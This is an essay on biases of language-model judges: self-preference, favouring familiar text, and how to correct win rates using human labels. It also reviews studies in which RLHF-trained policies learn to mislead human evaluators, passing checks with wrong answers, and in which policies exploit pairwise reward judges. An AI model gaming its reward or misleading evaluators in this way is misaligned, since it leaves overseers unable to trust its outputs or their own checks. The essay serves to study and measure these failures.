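*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from XSUM (one-sentence summaries) and CNN/DailyMail (three or four short highlights). Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of people, and had to say, in separate prompts, which summary it preferred and which it had written. The scores below are the average probability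 that the model gave to its own summary over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means no preference.

| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-3.5 had no consistent self-preference. It leaned towards its own summaries on XSUM and away from them on CNN/DailyMail, and it reversed 58% of its preferences when the order of the summaries changed.

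Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries, using 500 XSUM articles. On other XSUM articles, its self-recognition and self-preference scores both rose to 0.90. The two scores were correlated across many such fine-tuning runs, which they take as initial evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference.

Their control runs suggest a simpler explanation. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail articles to pick the summary with more vowels, its recognition and preference scores on that dataset both fell to about 0.17. The vowel, recognition and preference prompts all showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2". The fine-tuned model may have kept choosing the same kind of summary whatever the question was, which would make the two scores match even if neither caused the other.

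### Familiar text by other authors

Judges also favour familiar text that they did not write. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) grouped pairs of Chatbot Arena replies by the difference in their perplexity, then compared the judges' choices with people's votes. Four of six open models favoured the lower-perplexity (more familiar) reply more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, those four chose the more familiar reply about equally often whether they or another model had written it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also relied on perplexity more than people did. The analysis left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not supply the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

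The most direct evidence on GPT-3.5 comes from Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 score descriptions of sets of facts and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. They correlated the likelihood of each text with the amount by which GPT-3.5's score exceeded the human score. An unbiased judge would have a correlation of zero. GPT-3.5's was 0.38 on the descriptions and 0.43 on the corrections, about twice that of Llama 2 13B (0.17 and 0.21). On the descriptions, the bias was weakest for fluency (0.26) and strongest for relevance (0.43), although a sentence can be predictable and still irrelevant.

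These figures are approximate because Ohi and colleagues had to use Llama 2's likelihoods in place of GPT-3.5's. They also defined likelihood as the probability of the whole text. That probability normally falls with every added word, so some of the bias could be a preference for shorter sentences. Showing GPT-3.5 eight badly misjudged texts with the correct human scores reduced the correlations only slightly, to 0.32 and 0.37.

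*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found a similar bias in GPT-4 by comparing its ratings of news summaries with those of experts. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, while those it rated 2 averaged 8.2. For summaries that experts gave the same ratings, the averages were 6.4 and 6.8. GPT-4 also rated summaries lower when the source article was hard to predict, but this effect cancels out when two checkpoints summarise the same article.

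### When a model's own answers really are better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so studies of self-preference need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. Wataoka and colleagues define bias as the difference between these rates, which was 0.52 for GPT-4 and close to zero for GPT-3.5.

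This measure can be very inaccurate when the votes are noisy. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs. Suppose its reply was better in 95% of pairs and each voter had a 90% chance of picking the better one. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, because most of those votes would be mistakes. The perfect judge's measured bias would be 0.67, so a figure of 0.52 is weak evidence that GPT-4 favoured itself.

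Tasks with a checkable answer avoid noisy votes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, using pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict made this error less common.

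Even the 86% need not be favouritism, because a model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may make it again when judging. Distinguishing favouritism from repeated mistakes would require another judge of similar ability that had made different mistakes.

For open-ended questions, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdicts of three other models as the standard. Qwen2.5-72B's answers had a win rate against Llama-3.1-70B's of 52.3% when Qwen was the judge, 50.0% when Llama was, and 54.5% when the three outside models were. Qwen rated its own answers higher than Llama did but lower than the outside models did, so the gap between Qwen and Llama does not show self-preference. On a sample of 100 pairs, the outside models agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

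However, subtracting the win rate that outside models give a judge from the one it gives itself can make a weak judge look biased. Chen and colleagues report a self-preference of 41.7 points for the small Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose opponents included Llama-3.1-70B. A judge that guessed would give itself a 50% win rate. If the outside models gave it 8%, guessing alone would produce an apparent bias of 42 points.

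Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Who Judges Matters* by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four open model families compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge saw its own answers.

| Model family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
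|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The Yi judge rated Yi's answers more favourably than the other judges did, although its verdicts look neutral on their own. The average difference was 6.7 points. This may understate the bias, because 55% of the pairs changed winner when the order of the answers changed, and so counted as ties. Accounting for human labels on a smaller set did not reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed only moderately.

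Awuni and colleagues also recorded the likelihood each judge assigned to each answer. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for the others. In a regression, being from the same family added 0.299 to the log-odds of winning, but only 0.116 after controlling for the likelihood difference. In a close contest, these effects raise the chance of winning by about 7 and 3 percentage points. The drop doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since models from one family may both write in a certain way and favour that way of writing for good reasons.

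### What familiarity doesn't explain

Two other 2026 studies found biases that perplexity cannot fully explain. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judges two answers to a question, one in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. Differences in how easily the judges could predict the two answers accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference, since the correlation between preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4.

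Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rephrase the answers in each judge's own style, so that unfamiliar phrasing would not raise the perplexity of a familiar idea. To see what else mattered, they fitted one regression with perplexity alone and another that added the answers' language. For one multilingual judge, adding language explained much more for Yoruba but little more for Chinese. They warn that their perplexity measurements are noisy, which would make perplexity look less important than it is.

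Telling a judge who wrote a text can also change its verdict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from 200 ready-made sentences, then rate their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. This self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

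A judge scored a set 0.43 points higher on average when told it was "your own selection" than when told another language model had chosen it. Who had really chosen the set changed the score by only 0.02 points. In a repeat with research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity cannot be the main cause of self-preference here, because a judge's own choices should have been the most familiar to it. But they did not measure perplexity, and the models had not written any of the sentences, so familiarity had little chance to affect the results. The label result is more convincing, although it comes from single ratings. In the earlier pairwise experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the author labels on XSUM cut GPT-4's preference for its own summaries from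 0.73 to 0.32, and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46. The swap made little difference on CNN/DailyMail. A researcher comparing checkpoints should therefore keep the checkpoints' names out of the prompt, and check that neither policy's replies mention which model wrote them.

### Which checkpoint would benefit

What these results mean for two checkpoints is a matter of inference. For one prompt, the average number of nats (natural-log units) by which a policy's replies surprise a judge splits into two parts:

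average of −log J(y) = H(π) + KL(π ‖ J)

Here J(y) is the probability the judge would give to reply y, H(π) is the entropy of the policy π, and the KL term is the policy's distance from the judge. If all replies have the same length, dividing the total by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity.

If the judge writes much like an ordinary language model, optimisation will tend to move the policy away from it and raise the KL term, which favours the less-optimised policy. But training can also reduce variety, which lowers the entropy and makes replies easier to predict. Suppose replies are 100 tokens long. The early checkpoint has an entropy of 60 nats and a KL divergence from the judge of 20, for a total of 80 and a perplexity of 2.2. The late one has an entropy of 40 and a divergence of 30, for a total of 70 and a perplexity of 2.0. The late checkpoint's replies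 are more familiar to the judge even though its divergence from the judge is larger. The KL divergence that researchers usually report doesn't show which policy is more familiar to the judge, because it measures distance from the policy's own starting point.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through RLHF, so text in the style RLHF produces may be more familiar to them than plain text. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that a language model can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. Each model preferred its own reply, and people also preferred GPT-3.5's. A late checkpoint that had picked up GPT-4's habit of adding disclaimers might therefore score higher with GPT-4 as the judge but lower with people. Soumik found that most current judges strongly prefer markdown, which also fits this idea but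 could have other causes.

A side experiment by Panickssery and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They had judges compare summaries from the original models with summaries from versions fine-tuned on recognition and control tasks. The judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, giving the fine-tuned versions an average score of 0.46 after the researchers excluded runs that had broken down and produced only "1" or "2". The fine-tuning was not meant to improve the summaries and may have slightly damaged them. Without human verdicts on the same pairs, the result could reflect either familiarity or quality.

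Familiarity is probably too weak to explain a large defeat by itself. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation advantage in likelihood added about 3.6 points in a close contest. That study compared different model families, which are likely to differ more than two checkpoints do. Familiarity could easily explain a win rate of 53%, but probably not one of 65%. GPT-3.5 might be an exception, because its scores followed likelihood strongly in the tests by Ohi and colleagues.

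### A test for two checkpoints

To measure the effect of familiarity, a researcher can calculate ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the judge gives to each transcript after reading the prompt. The next step is to judge every pair in both orders and fit

log-odds that the judge picks the early checkpoint = a + b × (ℓ(early) − ℓ(late)) + c × (length difference)

The constant a is the preference that remains when the two transcripts are equally familiar and equally long. Suppose the early checkpoint wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 on the log-odds scale, and that its transcripts average 0.3 higher on ℓ, b is 0.8, and the lengths are the same. Familiarity then accounts for about 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), which leaves a at 0.17, or a win rate of roughly 54%.

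This adjustment can also remove justified preferences. The overoptimised summaries in which Huang and colleagues found no spaces between words would have very high perplexity, but GPT-3.5 was right to judge them worse. Adding human verdicts on some of the pairs to the regression as another term helps to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of poor quality.

Repeating the comparison with judges from other model families gives a stronger test, because the quality of the transcripts stays the same while their familiarity changes. If the early checkpoint still wins with judges to which the late one is more familiar, familiarity can't be the main reason for its wins. Familiarity probably is the main reason if the early checkpoint's win rate rises and falls with its familiarity across judges. Comparing the base and chat versions of one judge would show whether RLHF has made the judge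 prefer the tuned style, although base models are often poor judges.

The test requires the probability that a judge assigns to text supplied to it, which in practice is available only for open models. To test an old GPT-3.5 result, a researcher would have to use another model's probabilities, as Ohi and colleagues did.

A more direct experiment would change how predictable the text is without changing its quality. *Beyond the Surface* comes close. It used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite both sides' answers in the same lively style, and the self-preference of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The same could be done with transcripts from two checkpoints, but people would need to check the rewritten versions, because a good rewriter may also repair the faults that made one checkpoint worse.

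## When training raises approval more than quality

Training can raise a judge's approval of a policy by making good answers more common or by making bad answers harder to recognise. An approval rate or a win rate doesn't show which happened. Researchers can use human labels to tell the two apart, but only if they measure the judge's mistakes on each policy's own outputs. If the judge also supplied the training reward, a rise in its approval is very weak evidence of better quality.

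### Human judges and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the problem with human judges. The judges graded one answer at a time instead of comparing two, but a language model judge can err in the same way. The study's two tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could measure approval and correctness separately.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

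Wen and colleagues used PPO to further train fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments, the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule to imitate people, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Passing these tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for full correctness.

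Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to the QuALITY questions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which outputs came from the trained policy.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
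|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate in the last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so a change in which questions the policy answered correctly can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing.

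Nine of the ten students and over 70% of the readers made more mistakes on the trained policy, although they had not stopped trying. The readers used the full three minutes for both policies, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

On the reading task, the policy invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The untrained policy's arguments were often inconsistent, and one argument started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent. In programming, training made the code harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one example where both programs were wrong, the untrained policy's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear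 layout let evaluators spot a missing condition. The trained policy's program was hard to follow and passed 33% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed all three tests that the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. The policies became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, rewarding correctness did not improve the explanations, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure, which counted as a rejection. A judge who sees only the answer and the argument can therefore rate a policy lower after training has made it more accurate.

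### How much the training set-up explains

Wen and colleagues presented the effect as an unintended result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They found from the published code that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. Without it, a reward model can't assess whether an answer is correct, but it can still reward an argument that sounds good.

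The policy lacked information too, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens during PPO. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough to determine the answer. For those questions, the policy could earn more reward only by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

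They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing and shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The older model or the answer format had therefore apparently contributed to the original result. But people can approve more wrong answers even if accuracy stays flat, and nobody tested the new policies' answers on people, so the reruns do not show whether those policies would have misled them.

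The original team replied that popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Wen also pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges could not read the whole text. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations, and that the 2024 paper never explained the choice. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

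Both sides accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and the original team agree that the effect of details such as truncation is worth studying. They stand by the word "unintended" but grant that what counts as unintended is debatable. The re-examination shows that the QuALITY figures are a poor guide to what a well-built training run would do. It gives no reason to doubt the human measurements, in which evaluators who had the passage approved many more wrong answers from the trained policies.

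The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment. Its reward had an obvious gap, since a program could pass the two easiest tests and still be wrong. Many ordinary test suites have similar gaps.

### Why each policy needs its own error rates

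If a share p of a policy's answers is correct, a judge's approval rate is

approval = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge approves. Suppose half the answers are correct (p = 0.5) and the true positive rate is 0.9 at both an early and a late checkpoint, but training raises the false positive rate from 0.3 to 0.5. Approval rises from 60% to 70% with no gain in correctness.

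The same arithmetic shows whether people in Wen and colleagues' study approved correct answers as often after the model was trained. If p is the share of answers that are correct, the share of wrong verdicts is p × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate). Subtracting this from the approval rate leaves p × (2 × true positive rate − 1), which changes only with the true positive rate if p stays the same. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so the students recognised correct programs about as often as before, and nearly all the extra approval went to wrong ones. After task-specific training on the reading task, approval rose by 6.0 points and wrong verdicts by 15.6. About half the answers were correct, so the true positive rate must have fallen by roughly 10 points. People approved fewer right answers and more wrong ones, and the first change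 partly offset the second in the approval rate.

A researcher who knows both rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (approval − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction. For the late checkpoint in the example, it gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 50%, which is right. If the researcher measured the judge's mistakes only on the early checkpoint and reused those rates, the late checkpoint's estimate would be (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 67%, and the false gain would grow from 10 points to 17. Pooling the labels from both checkpoints would raise it to 20 points, because with an average false positive rate of 0.4, the correction gives 40% for the early checkpoint and 60% for the late one.

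Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, and that these rates are the same for the labelled sample and the outputs under test. This is reasonable when both sets come from the same policy. It did not hold for the policies that Wen and colleagues compared, where false positive rates differed by 18 to 24 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the damage from shared error rates on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a third, Mistral Large, marked each answer right or wrong. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

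| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared rates put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between the judge's true and false positive rates, known as Youden's J, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, a small mismatch in error rates produces a large error in the result.

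PPI++ is a more cautious method. It starts with the share of correct answers in a labelled sample from the policy, then adds

λ × (judge's approval of all outputs − judge's approval of the labelled outputs)

The weight λ shrinks as J falls, so if the judge is useless, the estimate relies on the labels alone. PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma ahead in biology, but it overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

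Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. If J is low or differs between the models, researchers should make weaker claims, even after a correction. On Wen and colleagues' reading task, J for the human evaluators was only about 0.04 after training with the general reward model, assuming that half the answers were correct. Because the correction divides by J, it would multiply any error in the measured approval rate by about 25.

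### Correcting a win rate between two checkpoints

The formula also works for a direct comparison of the early and late checkpoints if "correct" means that people prefer the late checkpoint's output. The true positive rate is then how often the judge picks the late checkpoint when people prefer it, and the false positive rate is how often the judge picks it when people prefer the early one. The labelled pairs must come from the same two checkpoints as the pairs under test. If researchers instead compare each checkpoint with a reference model, they need a separate labelled set for each checkpoint.

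Suppose a judge picks the late checkpoint on 45% of 1,000 pairs, so the early one appears to win. The judge and human readers also assess 200 further pairs, chosen at random. People prefer the late checkpoint on 100 of them, and the judge picks it on 70 of those. On the other 100, the judge picks the late checkpoint 20 times. The late checkpoint's corrected win rate is (0.45 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20), or 50%, so the two checkpoints are evenly matched.

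The correction has its own uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates from a small sample. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate θ as approximately

[ w(1 − w)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − f)²

Here w is the raw win rate on n pairs, and t and f are the true and false positive rates. People preferred the late checkpoint on m₁ of the labelled pairs and the early one on m₀. In the example, the standard error is 6.8 points.

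| Method | Late checkpoint's win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raw verdicts | 45% | 3 points |
| Corrected verdicts | 50% | 13 points |
| 200 human verdicts alone | 50% | 7 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | 6 points |

The raw result is wrong, although it looks decisive. The correction removes the bias but gives a less precise estimate than counting the 200 human votes. PPI++ is slightly more precise than the votes alone because the judge's 1,000 verdicts still carry some information.

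Lee and colleagues found much the same on Chatbot Arena. They used a tenth of the human votes to measure GPT-4.1 mini's errors, which let them reduce the bias in the win rates of all six models they tested. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges was accurate enough for corrected verdicts to be more precise than the human votes alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. By their formula, a judge comparing two evenly matched policies must be right about 85% of the time to be accurate enough, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited. GPT-4.1 mini met this requirement on AlpacaEval data. Few judges will meet it on close pairs from two checkpoints of one model, so estimates will usually have to rely mostly on human labels.

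### A pairwise judge as the reward

A pairwise judge can also supply the reward during training, but the learning algorithm needs a score for each output rather than a comparison between two. Liu and colleagues tried this as well as judges that score single answers. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They sampled eight outputs per group and scored each by its win rate against the other seven. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with single scores.

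Two small judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b. One answered directly and matched gpt-oss-120b's verdicts 90.0% of the time, but the policy trained with it learned to exploit it. The other reasoned first and matched 94.8%, and the policy trained with it kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, rated this 8-billion-parameter policy almost level with OpenAI's o3 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2 (86.2% against 86.8%). Yet this policy had also learned to write text that misleads judges. The reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 all overrated its outputs, although only the reasoning judge had supplied the reward.

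Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more successful example. To improve conversation in Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, the company trained a specialist version with GRPO and a pairwise judge, then merged that version's behaviour into the final model.

The judge compared each output in a group with an anchor, a fixed answer to the same prompt by another model, rather than with the other outputs, so eight outputs needed only eight comparisons. When the anchor was too weak, the policy won nearly every comparison from the start and had little to learn from, because GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group. Anchors from mid-sized models became too easy to beat by the end of training. Reflection AI checked the anchors for factual errors and outdated claims, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate answer passed.

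The judge compared the two answers on nine qualities, such as correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly against the policy's answer to strongly for it. The training software converted the verdict to a reward from 0 to 1. Scoring each answer alone had worked less well, because the scores in a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Using the judge's underlying preference scores as a continuous reward also failed, because it gave almost the full reward for trivial advantages.

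To deal with position bias, Reflection AI fixed the order for each prompt, so the policy's answer was either always first or always second within a group. If the first slot adds 0.25 to every reward in the group, it also adds 0.25 to the average, and each output's advantage over the average stays the same. This avoids judging every pair twice. The bias doesn't fully cancel at the ends of the scale. For example, outputs that deserve 0.75 and 1 would both get 1.

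The judge also preferred longer answers, so Reflection AI subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. Two further graders lowered the reward for other tricks, such as unnecessary follow-up questions, self-praise and unwarranted refusals. Reflection AI used human labels to set the weight of each of these warnings.

### How a judge's small preferences spread

Reflection AI also worked out which habits a reward would encourage before starting a training run. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share s of the policy's outputs, and its average reward is g standard deviations above that of the alternatives in the same group. The log-odds of the behaviour then change at a rate of about

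2c × g × s(1 − s)

where c is a constant for the training recipe. The researchers estimated s and g from a few dozen groups of outputs at the starting checkpoint and fitted c on one completed run. The equation correctly predicted whether particular misbehaviours would spread or die out under different rewards. A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, and across 318 runs its predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Reflection AI used such forecasts to adjust the reward and reduce needless markdown and formulaic structure.

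The equation implies that an exploit can stay rare for a long time and then spread suddenly. If g stays constant, a behaviour's share grows more than 600 times as fast when half the outputs show it as when 1% do. That would fit the slow start and late surge in Liu and colleagues' single-answer experiments. Finding few exploits in outputs from early in training is therefore weak evidence that a late checkpoint has few.

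### Who can certify the result

Even with these precautions, Reflection AI needed three attempts. With the first recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, much as it had for the overoptimised summarisers. The second recipe used stronger judges and anchors, but progress soon stalled. The third fixed the exploits the team had found, and quality rose throughout training. Several things changed between recipes, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

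The training reward could not have shown the collapse. A policy gets the same reward for a wrong answer that the judge approves as for a right one, and training makes both more common. The judge's approval rises with either kind of answer, so a judge used in training can't also certify the result. The policies that collapsed in Liu and colleagues' experiments likewise kept high scores from their own training judges.

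Reflection AI measured quality in an "arena", using a separate judge to compare each candidate model with six others on 455 prompts. The team converted the results to Elo ratings. They regularly adjusted the judge's instructions to match new human labels, which they collected every two weeks on the latest checkpoints' answers to 200 to 300 prompts. Old labels would not have been enough, because people's overall preferences depended most on how fully an answer covered the request in early checkpoints, but less on coverage and more on focus in later ones.

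The arena judge was only partly independent of the reward. Reflection AI calibrated both on human labels, using the same nine qualities, so an answer that exploited a gap in those criteria might have scored too well on both. The team also revised its recipe twice in response to arena results, which could have indirectly adapted the policy to that judge. The judge agreed with the human labels better than people agreed with one another, but each label averaged the three closest of five ratings, which removes much of the disagreement that makes people hard to predict.

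The best evidence that training worked is therefore the final test with human raters. Beam's arena rating was about 44 points above that of GLM 5.2, a larger open model, a gap that implies Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons between them. With human raters, it won 56.3%. The match is this close partly by luck, because if the test was about the size of the regular labelling rounds, its margin of error was around 6 points and the true figure could be between 50% and 62%. The result still rules out the kind of failure in which a judge's scores rise sharply and people see no improvement. About 800 human comparisons would have narrowed the margin to 3.5 points and shown much more clearly whether people prefer Beam.
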